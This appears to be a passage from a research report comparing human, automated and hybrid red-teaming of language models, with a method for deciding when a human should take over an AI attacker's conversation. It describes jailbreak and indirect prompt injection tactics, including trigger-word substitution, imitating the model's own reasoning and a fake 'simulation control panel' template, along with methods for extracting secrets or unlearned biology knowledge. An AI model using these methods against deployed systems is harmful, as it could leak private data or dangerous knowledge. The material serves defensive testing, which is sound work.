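The targets were four versions of a small Llama 3 model, each with a different defence against harmful requests. For each of 240 such requests, a tester had up to 30 minutes in an ordinary chat interface. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started over without seeing the first one's notes. A human reviewer and then GPT-4o had to agree that the result was harmful. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester could try.

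Li and colleagues compared the testers with six automated attacks, each limited to a single message. The last column counts a request as a success if any of the six attacks worked.

| Defence | Human testers | Best automated attack | All six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

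The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result. On the other three defences, people beat the combined automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, and successful attacks took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence.

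The testers' comments show how they adapted to each target. The RR defence made the model break into gibberish when certain words came up, and the conversation could not recover. Some testers worked out which words triggered it, then started again and agreed on substitutes with the model before asking for what they wanted. An automated attacker that scored the gibberish as an ordinary failure would have had no signal to prompt a search for those words. Another defence, CYGNET, was often beaten by one tester who asked the model to reverse the meaning of its answer. This hardly ever worked on LAT, so the tester switched to an approach that relied on tone.

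These tests measured harmful output, but Li and colleagues also ran one that comes closer to an extraction failure. Developers sometimes try to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. The team used an unlearning method called RMU to remove biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge fell from 70.7% to 28.0%, close to what guessing would give.

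The team then turned 43 of the questions into open-ended ones and tried to get the answers out of the model. Human testers succeeded on 51.2% of them, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined and 11.6% for the best single attack. The testers had no technical experience in biosecurity, but they could spend unlimited time on each question and worked for 240 hours in total. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the model, and a developer who used only those automated attacks would have found half as much of it as the human testers did.

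Li and colleagues stress that the human testers worked under a broader threat model. They could hold a conversation and choose between three settings for how random the replies were, while each automated attack had to succeed in one turn. Two of the automated attacks, however, had the advantage of access to the model's internal workings. The team left out Crescendo, an automated attack that uses several turns, because its code was not yet available. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of using human testers from the benefit of having a conversation. Human testing also cost orders of magnitude more, and Li and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it is superior.

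Automated attackers can now hold conversations, as in Zhang and Yang's simulations, so the size of the gap between manual and automated attacks in 2024 is weak evidence of its size today. But a defence that looks almost perfect against single messages can still fail in a conversation.

Li and colleagues published the successful attacks as a dataset of 537 conversations containing 2,912 prompts, with the testers' notes on their tactics. They removed the model's replies and the most sensitive material. They suggest using the dataset to train automated attackers that work over several turns. The testing was not purely manual, since one tester had another chatbot write fake scholarly articles and used them to persuade the target.

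### People against an automated search

The competition that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025 put people and a program on more equal terms. Its 40 challenges used simulated tasks in which an AI agent handles messages, travel bookings or office work. In each challenge, participants tried to make the agent carry out an attacker's goal by writing text that it would read in the result of a tool call. Some goals were actions such as sending an unauthorised email, so the results are not rates of extraction failures.

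Participants could read the agent's reasoning and learned immediately whether an attack had worked. However, the organisers hid the models' names and did not reveal that some challenges included a defence. Real attackers often know as little about their target, but they can rarely read its reasoning.

The prizes totaled $20,000, including $8,000 for the top scorer. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. People who had already broken a challenge therefore had a reason to keep looking for a shorter attack. This was a good way to get varied attacks, but it makes the success rate of submissions a poor measure of a challenge's difficulty.

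Nasr and colleagues compared the participants with an automated search on the 29 scenarios that both had attacked. In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new variants of earlier attempts, and another model scored how close each one came to the goal. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The best participant used as few as 50 queries.

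The 100% figure combines the results of up to several hundred people, while the search ran only once on each scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would do much better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run. They also note that people put more effort into some scenarios than others. The comparison is good evidence that a crowd finds failures that one search misses, but weak evidence that a skilled person is better than a program.

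The competition is also a useful check on the LeakAgent study, where the PromptGuard filter stopped a fixed list of human-written prompts. Live attackers in the competition, who could see what happened and try again, got past a version of the same filter. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the filter in place, compared with 9.3% in the same scenario without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. More probably, the people who tried the two challenges differed in skill or effort.

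Nasr and colleagues reviewed the attacks the search produced and noticed no strategy that was new to the literature or the internet. They do not report the same check on the human attacks, so this is only indirect evidence that people are more creative.

They recommend that AI companies continue human red-teaming and give the testers full details of any defences. They also advise researchers who propose a defence to spend time trying to break it by hand, and to make it easy for others to try.

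GPT-Red has since changed the picture for indirect prompt injection, where it did far better than people.

### What competitions add

The human attackers in that comparison had taken part in another public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It ran for three weeks in late 2025 and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

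Participants found successful attacks against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even for Opus, they found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end, so the participants had apparently not run out of attacks.

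This competition offers better evidence of human invention than the earlier one. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies. The most successful, with a success rate of 4.3%, was to imitate the target's own reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red exploited the same weakness, which OpenAI described as new. People found it without GPT-Red, whether or not they found it first.

The most widely effective attack was a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Sixty-three nearly identical versions of it, all from one participant, worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Dziemian and colleagues found five such families of attack, four of which each came from a single person.

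A company that hires a handful of testers may not hire any of those four people, which is a good argument for opening the test to anyone. The results also depend heavily on who enters. Without that one participant, the competition could have made nine models look safer than they were.

Dziemian and colleagues later replayed a selection of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. Skilled people therefore produce the most useful test material when they attack the hardest targets.

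The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped with the analysis and explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* why it values these competitions. Real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to a particular target, so a fixed set of test attacks soon goes out of date. A competition shows how current models and defences hold up against people who do the same. CAISI considers this most valuable for models that already resist the known attacks. The data also helps CAISI design later tests, and the differences between models can help buyers, who cannot assume that a more capable model is safer.

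Attackers in the competition saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would need to find out first. But each attack was a single piece of text, so the competition did not test the gradual escalation that people are supposed to be good at. Organisers also cannot be sure that entrants to a public competition work manually. Nasr and colleagues suspected that some of their entrants might be using scripts to send submissions.

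AI companies have continued to pay for competitions since GPT-Red appeared. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the same competition ran again several times in 2026, most recently in August. Reflection and other AI companies are also sponsoring a three-week public contest, with large prizes, for indirect prompt injection against agents as customers use them. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

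### Attacks that would not fool a person

Critics of manual testing argue that people mostly try tricks that might work on people. An AI agent can fall for something no human would believe, and a human tester may never think to try it. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a Microsoft Research paper. They suspect that the same blind spot affects the whole development of a model. The model learns from text about how people deceive each other, from human judgments about what counts as a threat, and from tests by people who try the attacks they can imagine.

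When researchers asked a language model for manipulative negotiating tactics, it produced familiar ones, such as opening with an extreme offer or claiming authority. To get stranger ideas, they gave a model 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from game theory to Soviet history, and had it turn each one into about 12 tactics, for a total of about 30,000. One tactic, based on an article about neural networks, was for a buyer to claim that its payment software was mathematically unable to offer more than a certain price.

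They tested these in a simulated sale of coffee beans. The seller has ten beans that it values at $4 each, and the buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8, so both gain from any price in between. The two agents negotiate for five turns. A seller that accepts less than $4 a bean makes a loss.

GPT-5 first played both sides for 1,000 rounds without any special strategy, and every deal left both sides better off. Huang and colleagues then gave the buyer the strange strategies and tried three models as the seller:

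| Seller | Negotiations that ended in a loss for the seller |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

The conversations also became more varied, with roughly half as much repeated phrasing. Huang and colleagues point out that a loss in one of every 200 transactions would be serious for an agent managing someone's bank account.

Defenders of manual testing have several replies. The experiment is about bargaining, and a seller that accepts a bad price has not disclosed anything it should have protected. The rates for the two stronger models are low. Huang and colleagues say only that the models handled conventional tactics well and give no loss rate for them, so it is hard to tell how much the strangeness of the other tactics contributed. No human testers took part, so the claim that people would have missed these strategies is untested.

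Good evidence also shows that people do think of absurd approaches. Huang and colleagues themselves mention *Wall Street Journal* journalists who persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine to give away snacks, partly by showing it fabricated official documents. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had invented worlds with opposite morals, or asked for forbidden instructions in the form of a poem. A person also wrote the most widely effective attack in the 2025 competition, the simulation with a control panel, which would not fool a person either.

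These replies answer the objection that people lack the imagination for such attacks, but not the objection that they can't run enough conversations by hand. Zhang and Yang's automated search ran hundreds of conversations to find the fake confirmation, a strange attack that does cause leaks. GPT-5's loss rate was 0.5%, and GLM 5.2 leaked at a similar rate, once in 168 conversations. A person testing by hand could easily miss failures that rare.

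## The case for an AI attacker with a human who can take over

Supporters of hybrid testing want the AI to start every conversation because it can hold far more of them than a person can. They want a person to step in where human judgment could change the result.

The mention of the diabetes nurse in the clinic example was one such moment. Takeover is worth the person's time only if these moments are common enough and easy enough to find. Most published work on hybrid testing studies other ways of dividing the attack between a person and an AI, so its results may not apply to takeover.

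### Who controls what

In their survey, Purpura and colleagues separate systems in which people guide an AI that generates attacks from tools that help people run their own. A finer division depends on who controls what:

| Form | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Rewrites an idea in many versions | Supplies the idea, and may pick or edit the results |
| Assistance | Suggests changes to a draft | Writes and edits the message |
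| Review | Writes each message | Approves, edits or replaces each message before the target receives it |
| Direction | Chooses and runs the attacks | Sets the goal, reads the results and redirects the AI |
| Takeover | Writes the start of a conversation | Writes the rest |
| Branching | Writes a conversation, or part of one | Copies it up to a chosen reply and tries another continuation |

These forms need very different amounts of human attention. A reviewer has to be present for every message, while someone directing an agent can leave it alone for hours. With variation, the person may finish before the attack starts. The test then counts as automated under this report's definitions, even though a person supplied the ideas.

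*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a program that attacks models with methods from a library and has a separate part that proposes new methods. The success rate was 75% with only human-developed methods in the library, 78% with only machine-proposed ones, and higher with both (82% in the paper's results table, 86% in its text). Human and machine methods evidently complement each other, but the experiment did not measure what a person contributes during an attack.

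A person who takes over from the AI attacker inherits everything it has said, including its mistakes, because the target still has those messages in its input. Branching is similar to takeover, but it lets the person go back to a point before the mistakes and continue from there.

### Review and branching in PyRIT

PyRIT is an open-source toolkit that Microsoft's AI red team built for its own work. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* describes PyRIT's basic automated attack as a loop in which an attacking model writes a message, the target replies, and a scorer judges progress. The loop ends when the attack succeeds or reaches a turn limit. A variant called Crescendo starts with harmless requests and escalates. If the target refuses, Crescendo backs up and tries a different approach, up to a set number of times. Microsoft recommends an attacking model without content moderation, since a moderated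 one may refuse to write the attacks.

A PyRIT converter is a step that transforms a message before the target receives it, for example by translating it. Microsoft's *Human in the Loop Converter* describes one that hands this step to a person:

1. The attacking model proposes a message, and the program waits.
2. The person sends the message unchanged, edits it, or runs it through another converter.
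3. The target replies.
4. The person sees the reply on its way to the scorer and can change it.
5. The attacking model uses the resulting feedback to write its next message.

The log keeps both the AI's original message and the version the target received. This matters because an edit can replace the AI's work completely. In Microsoft's example, the reviewer replaces one long paragraph with three words.

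Microsoft says the person will probably not need to edit the target's replies, but doing so lets a reviewer steer the attacking model without taking over. In the clinic test, the reviewer could add a note to the reply about the nurse, pointing out that it hints at the diagnosis, and the attacking model might then pursue the hint. The scorer then judges text that the target did not write, so a tester who edits replies should keep the unedited version and use it to decide whether a leak occurred.

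Microsoft's *PyRIT GUI (CoPyRIT)* lists this converter as deprecated and schedules its removal for version 0.13. PyRIT has since reached version 1.1.0, which came out in September 2026, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*. Microsoft now points users to CoPyRIT, a browser-based interface.

In CoPyRIT, a person types messages to the target and reads the replies. Buttons on each reply let the person clone the conversation up to that point, either as another conversation within the same attack or as the start of a new attack, while the original stays unchanged. A tester could make three copies of the clinic conversation up to the reply about the nurse, ask a different follow-up question in each, and compare the answers.

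According to Microsoft, the interface also labels every attack with its operator's name, and nobody can remove the label. An operator can read a colleague's old attack but can't add to it. To continue it, the operator has to branch it into a new attack with its own record. The same rule applies when the target has changed since the original attack.

These controls suit a takeover after an attack has finished better than one during a live run. Microsoft's *PyRIT* presents CoPyRIT as a tool for "human-led" red-teaming and lists automated attacks as a separate feature. The interface guide explains how to reopen past attacks but mentions no button for interrupting a running one. A tester would probably let the AI finish, then open the saved conversation and branch from the most promising reply.

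Cloning copies only the text of a conversation. If the clinic's assistant has since moved the patient's appointment, a branch from an earlier reply will no longer match the calendar. Testers therefore also need to restore the databases when an agent can change them. The target may also answer the same message differently in two copies, so one failed branch does not rule out a line of attack.

### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

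*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) explains why Microsoft moved to a mix of people and programs. By October 2024, its red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Fully manual testing had become impractical as the number of products and the range of risks grew. PyRIT, the team's automation framework, helped it find serious vulnerabilities sooner, cover more kinds of risk, and repeat attacks often enough to estimate how likely a failure was.

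Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless warn against using such tools to remove people from red-teaming. People still decide which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems, and recognise new kinds of harm. They also check the judging models, which work well on simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Such a judge could miss a hint about a patient's diagnosis.

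In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a less widely spoken language to find out which internal functions a system had. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the system generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote the injections by hand. An automated attacker rewarded only for private data would have received no reward for finding the list of functions, because it contained no private data.

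This is an account of experience, without success rates for each mode or a record of how often a person took over from an AI. It is good evidence that a large team needed both people and automation, but it cannot show which way of dividing the work between them finds the most leaks.

### Tools that speed up a human attacker

The idea of helping human attackers with a program is older than today's chatbots. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested it on a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. This one read short pieces of fiction and rejected those in which a character got hurt. Paid contractors tried to write passages containing an injury that it would accept as safe.

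The team collected attacks in three rounds. Contractors first worked without help. GPT-3 then paraphrased their successful examples, and the program kept the versions that still fooled the classifier. In the last round, contractors used an editing tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier. When they clicked a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the injury score most.

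Contractors worked faster with the tool, both against the original classifier and against one trained on all three rounds of attacks:

| Classifier | Average time per successful attack, no tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Trained on earlier attacks | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool cut the time needed by 35% in the first case and 41% in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without it.

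The paraphrasing round shows why people still need to check machine-generated variations. It added 12,514 examples to the training data, compared with 1,492 from the contractors working alone. But human labellers found that only 21% of the paraphrases described an injury, compared with 46% of the examples the contractors wrote unaided and 62% of those they wrote with the tool.

This experiment shows that people can attack faster with help from a program. The program only assisted the person, who controlled every message. It relied on the classifier's scores and internal workings, which an outside attacker would not have, and the target could not hold a conversation or leak a secret.

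*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, combines AI variation with human editing. A person describes a character, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother, and an AI rewrites a list of harmful requests as that character might put them. The person can then edit the results and ask the AI for more suggestions.

The researchers first tested the rewriting with no person involved. Averaged over six target models, an existing automated method succeeded 15.3% of the time. The success rate rose to 22.3% when the AI also invented expert characters to write as. Two everyday characters written by the researchers did slightly worse than the existing method, so a character does not help by itself.

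Eleven professionals who evaluate and red-team AI then tried the interactive version. They spent about 10 minutes attacking by hand, 10 minutes with an AI that rewrote requests according to fixed categories, and 30 minutes with the characters. Participants who made more edits to the AI's rewrites tended to have more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who created more characters tended to have fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that refining a promising message works better than asking for more starting points.

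This correlation would support takeover if it held up, since success seems to depend on the person's work after the AI's draft. But success may also lead to more editing, because people who are making progress have a reason to continue. Each edit was also another attempt, so people who edited more had more chances to succeed. The sample was tiny. Everyone went through the sessions in the same order, so Deng and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the tool from practice or tiredness. The paper is also inconsistent about one participant, who is counted as having no successes in the correlation but is described elsewhere as jailbreaking the model after editing a rewrite. All the requests were for harmful content, so the study did not test whether takeover helps people extract secrets.

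### One operator and 674 attacks

Directing the AI leaves it much more freedom. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent built by their company, Dreadnode. An operator types a goal in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of transforming a message, writes a program to run them, and summarises the results. The operator can then ask for a different method or tell the agent to focus on areas where attacks partly succeeded.

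In one case study, an operator used an AI agent to attack Meta's Llama Scout with 68 goals. The agent ran 674 attacks, comprising 7,727 attempts, in about three hours. The operator wrote no code and only described the goals and reviewed the results.

Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, but their results table lists 401 full jailbreaks (59.5% of the attacks), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The 85% matches the 573 attacks that produced a "finding" of any severity. Of these, 421 were of medium severity or higher, the same as the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined. The remaining 152 low-severity findings therefore seem to be refusals, and 59.5% is the better estimate of how often the attacks worked. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged them. Operators can correct its judgments, which automatically updates the totals.

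The study shows that one person can start a large amount of testing. The claim that the agent shortens the work from weeks to hours is less well supported, because nobody timed an expert on the same task. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and that a full assessment would take days. None of the 68 goals concerned leaks, although the toolkit can score leaked passwords and system prompts.

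The search for the 16-character codes is still the best evidence on directing an agent to find leaks. But nobody ran the same agent without the researcher's guidance, so the value of that guidance is unknown.

### The missing test of takeover

There appears to be no published controlled test of a human taking over mid-conversation in an extraction attack. The closest comparison is in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), where people who mixed manual and automated methods succeeded less often than those who used only automation (63.1% against 76.9%), but it does not isolate the effect of takeover. The paper also suggests the opposite order, with people finding a promising line of attack and a program then exploring it systematically.

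A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would let an AI attacker talk to the target and stop it at points chosen by a rule set in advance, because people who chose when to take over would pick conversations that were about to succeed anyway. They would then make three copies of each conversation. The same AI would continue the first copy, a person the second, and another AI that had no part in the opening the third, all with the same number of messages. If the person and the new AI did equally well, the benefit of a human takeover would come from a fresh look at the conversation, which is easy to automate.

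Such a test would also need several people. Nasr and colleagues note that human attackers in open competitions range from highly skilled to largely inexperienced, so an average can understate what the skilled ones can do.

### When to take over

For now, testers have to decide by reasoning. Suppose that at some point in a conversation, *p* is the chance that the person would get the secret by taking over and *q* is the chance that the AI would get it if left alone. The takeover costs *t* hours of the person's time, including reading. If the person would otherwise find *r* leaks an hour, taking over is worthwhile when

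(*p* − *q*) / *t* > *r*.

The AI is probably stuck if the target keeps refusing in nearly the same words, if the AI's messages have become variations on one idea, or if the AI has used up most of its permitted retries. These signs mean that *q* is low. The attack is probably close to succeeding if a refusal mentions the protected subject, or if a reply contains a detail that the target could only have taken from the protected record. These signs mean that *p* is high.

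A person shouldn't take over just because the AI attacker is stuck, or just because it is close to succeeding. A stuck AI may be facing a target that nobody can break, and one that is close may finish without help. The best time to take over is when a person sees progress in a reply that the program classifies as a failure, as with the reply about the nurse.

Some invented numbers for the clinic show what bad timing costs. Suppose that a person working alone would find 1.5 leaks an hour:

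| Moment of takeover | *p* | *q* | Minutes needed | Extra successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the second refusal | 10% | 8% | 10 | 0.1 |
| After the mention of the nurse | 60% | 10% | 5 | 6.0 |
| Ten messages later, continuing from there | 30% | 5% | 8 | 1.9 |
| Ten messages later, branching back to the nurse | 60% | 5% | 8 | 4.1 |

A person who takes over after the second refusal has no clue to follow and has to search, which the AI could do almost as well for much less money. That person would do better to test alone. If the tester waits too long, there is a longer conversation to read, and the target may be more likely to refuse because its input now contains ten more suspicious requests. A real service might also have ended the session. Branching from an earlier point in the conversation undoes most of the harm from waiting, provided that the tester can restore that state.

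The person taking over should read the whole conversation before writing anything. The clinic's AI attacker pretended to be a colleague in its third message, so a person who reads only the last reply might write as the patient and give the assistant a good reason to be suspicious. The person also needs to know which ideas have already failed, or their first few messages may repeat them.

Ideally, the human who takes over has not read the patient's record. Someone who already knows the diagnosis may ask questions an ordinary caller wouldn't think of, and see hints where a caller would see none. Someone else can hold the record and judge the replies.

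The person also needs to know their own rules for the test, which may differ from the AI's. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) finds that instructions for AI attackers commonly tell them to disregard constraints, while instructions for people vary considerably. If the AI is allowed to impersonate staff but the person is not, the person may be unable to continue the AI's conversation. The team should settle both sets of rules before the test. It should also record the exact message at which the person took over, because otherwise nobody can tell later how much each attacker contributed.

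### Whether supervision uses up the time saved

Critics of hybrid testing object that watching the AI takes a person as long as attacking. This is largely right if the person reviews every message. If a reviewer had spent 30 seconds on each of the 7,727 attempts in Dreadnode's case study, the three-hour run would have taken more than 64 hours. Even reading each of the 674 attacks once, at two minutes apiece, would have taken over 22 hours.

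Takeover can avoid this only if a program selects the conversations for a person to review. This creates a more serious problem, because people help in a takeover mainly by noticing what the scoring rule misses. If the program uses the same rule to choose which conversations they see, they will never see the replies it misses, such as the one about the nurse.

The alert therefore has to be broader than the rule that decides whether a leak occurred. For the clinic, it might flag any reply that mentions an illness, a treatment or a specialist. Many of these replies would be harmless, such as general advice about flu vaccinations. Suppose 10 of 200 conversations contain a real opening, and the alert flags 40, including 8 of those 10. At two minutes each, a person could read the flagged conversations in 80 minutes, or 10 minutes per opening found. Reading all 200 would take 400 minutes, or 40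 minutes per opening.

The alert in this example misses two openings, and the testers would not know. They could estimate how many it misses by reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. This takes more time, but without it, a test that finds no leaks could just mean that the alert was poor.

It also helps if the AI never has to wait for a person. If a reviewer must approve each message, the attack stops whenever the reviewer is away. If conversations are saved, the AI can run overnight and a person can branch from the best ones in the morning. The time saved in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment suggests that a shared attack need not waste human time, but their contractors were attacking throughout and did not have to supervise anyone.

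### Whether the AI's opening narrows the person's ideas

A person who takes over after reading four messages built around a booking request may keep thinking about bookings, even if a completely different approach would work better. Psychologists call this anchoring. If the effect is strong, the person will add less of the variety they were brought in to provide.

The interviews and observations in *PersonaTeaming* offer some evidence both for and against anchoring. All 11 participants kept building on the AI's rewrites, which is consistent with anchoring but is also how the tool was meant to be used. But all of them were surprised by rewrites based on characters they had written themselves, and several said the AI's suggestions helped when they were stuck. One participant read a suggestion to stress technical skill and instead wrote about somebody with an urgent deadline and no technical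 support, which worked.

Deng and colleagues conclude that suggestions work best as provocations that people are free to ignore. They also found that participants were less reluctant to push for harmful content when writing as an invented character than as themselves, so a persona supplied by an AI could make some people bolder attackers. But these participants were editing single messages. Someone who takes over a conversation has less freedom, because the target's next reply depends partly on what the AI has already said.

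In Li and colleagues' 2024 experiment with human testers, the second tester avoided the problem by starting again without the first one's notes. This kept the second tester independent but lost whatever the first one had learned. A hybrid team could compromise by giving the person only the target's rules and the useful clue, in this case that the assistant mentioned a diabetes nurse, and asking for a few ideas before showing the AI's messages. The person could then try the best idea in a branch and, if it fails, in a new conversation.

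## What direct comparisons of the modes show

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, by Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, is the largest comparison of automated, hybrid and manual attacks on the same targets. It analyses 214,271 messages that 1,674 users sent between February 2024 and March 2025 to 30 challenges on Crucible, a free website where the company Dreadnode sets challenges in attacking AI systems.

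In many of the challenges, a language model guards a secret string called a flag. Users could type into a chat page or send messages from a program, and Dreadnode gave them sample code for doing so. The site checked automatically whether a user had solved the challenge. Mulla and colleagues counted one user's work on one challenge as one case:

| How the user worked on the challenge | Cases | Solved |
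|---|---|---|
| Automated sessions only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both automated and manual sessions ("hybrid") | 187 | 63.1% |
| Manual sessions only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |

The paper's main figure for automation, 69.5%, combines the first two rows. The paper also says that only 5.2% of users used automation, but this seems to be the share of cases (347 of about 6,630) rather than users.

The study can't show that a program does best alone or that a person's involvement makes it do worse, although its results suggest both if taken at face value. Users chose their own mode, and the researchers had to infer afterwards which one it had been.

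### How the study sorted users into modes

Nobody recorded who or what wrote each message, so Mulla and colleagues worked from the logs:

1. They split each user's messages on a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after five minutes of silence.
2. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 in any minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. These rules settled 7,603 of the 19,823 sessions, and the researchers labelled another 159 by hand.
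3. They trained a classifier on these labels. It relied most heavily on the number of messages.
4. Two language models then read the suspicious sessions, and a vote from either was enough to label one automated. GPT-4o flagged 881 sessions and Claude 3.7 only 580.

A session's assigned mode depends partly on its number of messages. Someone who typed eight messages, lost interest and left counts as a manual failure, and a program that gave up after eight messages would probably count as manual too. Classifying sessions this way biases the comparison in favour of automation.

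The automated label also covers more than AI attackers. It would probably apply to a script that sends a list of messages written by a person. Mulla and colleagues say their method probably labels some manual sessions as automated, especially when people type at a regular pace.

"Hybrid" is also defined loosely. It describes a user who had at least one manual and one automated session on the same challenge, even if the sessions were days apart and the user never took over a conversation from an AI. Users who solved a challenge by hand had little reason to write a script for it, so many of the hybrid users had presumably tried by hand and failed. Their 63.1% would then be the success rate of people who had already had trouble with the challenge, and one would expect it to be lower than the rate for people who automated from the start.

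The gap between the automated and hybrid rates is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 23 percentage points if the cases are treated as independent, but one user can account for several cases, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The result is very weak evidence against hybrid testing and no evidence about takeover.

Automation's lead over manual work is harder to dismiss, because very little of it seems to come from people automating the easier challenges. By a rough calculation from the paper's rounded percentages for each challenge, users who automated would have solved about 48% of their cases if they had succeeded only as often as manual users did on the same challenges. That is almost exactly the manual average.

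That leaves differences between the people, differences in how many messages they sent, and any real advantage automation has. People who can write an attack program, and care enough to do it, are probably better and more persistent attackers than the average visitor. At the other extreme, 41.1% of users never solved a challenge.

### The challenges about extraction

At least 15 of the 30 challenges test whether a target will give up protected information. Others ask the user to make a model repeat a given phrase or run a forbidden command. Automation did better on ten of those 15 and manual work on five. A selection shows how few people some of these results depend on (the automated column includes hybrid cases):

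| Challenge | What the target protects | Users | Share who automated | Manual success | Automated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| extractor | Embedded knowledge | 831 | 2% | 33% | 27% |
| bear4 | Text in the system prompt | 492 | 8% | 84% | 95% |
| whatistheflag | A flag in the system prompt | 394 | 5% | 71% | 100% |
| whatistheflag3 | The same, with stronger protection | 222 | 6% | 51% | 50% |
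| squeeze2 | A flag too long for the reply limit | 94 | 6% | 57% | 50% |
| librarian | Database records | 82 | 5% | 41% | 25% |
| popcorn | A hidden database table | 26 | 85% | 0% | 50% |

On the "extractor" challenge, which had the most users, manual work did slightly better than automation. But the rounded percentages are consistent only with 15 people automating and four of them succeeding, so one more automated success would have closed the gap. On "popcorn", only four people worked manually, so their failure is also weak evidence.

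Mulla and colleagues describe one successful automated session and one successful manual session. In "popcorn", a program got the secret with its 614th message, after hundreds of small changes to a database request. The target refused the request but printed the contents of the table in the same reply, so an attacker that discarded every refusal would have missed the leak. In "whatistheflag", a person succeeded with the twelfth message by presenting the request as part of a riddle. The researchers picked these sessions as illustrations, and either attack could have come from a person or a program.

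Most of the targets ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral or Llama models, which are far behind today's, and the attack programs are just as dated. So even a perfect comparison from that period would be a poor guide to how a person compares with GPT-Red.

### Why the solving times do not settle which mode is faster

The paper reports a median solving time of 11.6 minutes for automated work and 1.5 minutes for manual work. It gives manual work as about 5.2 times as fast, but the ratio of those medians is 7.7. It also reports a median of 22 minutes for users who solved a challenge. The median of a combined group must lie between the medians of its parts, so the three medians cannot all measure the same thing.

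Solve times would be hard to interpret even if the figures were consistent. They run from a user's first message and include breaks. They exclude time spent writing a program before that message, but if a user types for an hour and then writes a script that works, the hour counts towards the automated time. Mulla and colleagues also point out that a user who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes will not bother to automate it, so quick successes end up in the manual group whatever the merits of the two modes.

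### What the number of messages can explain

Suppose that every message has the same 0.5% chance of extracting the secret, whoever writes it, and that the messages are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* messages is

1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Mulla and colleagues report that manual sessions averaged 8.0 messages and automated sessions 472.5. If each message had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a session of 8 messages would succeed about 4% of the time and a session of 472 about 91% of the time. Two equally skilled attackers could therefore have very different success rates because one of them sent more messages.

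However, an average of 472.5 messages cannot be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 messages, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. If the manual average is correct, the automated sessions averaged about 72 messages. The same formula then gives a success rate of about 30%, still far above 4%.

On those corrected figures, manual users solved at least one case for every 51 messages, while users who automated solved at most one for every 260. A few outliers strongly affect these rates. One challenge, "brig1", received 55,201 messages and only 14 people solved it, and one user sent 37,698 messages across the site.

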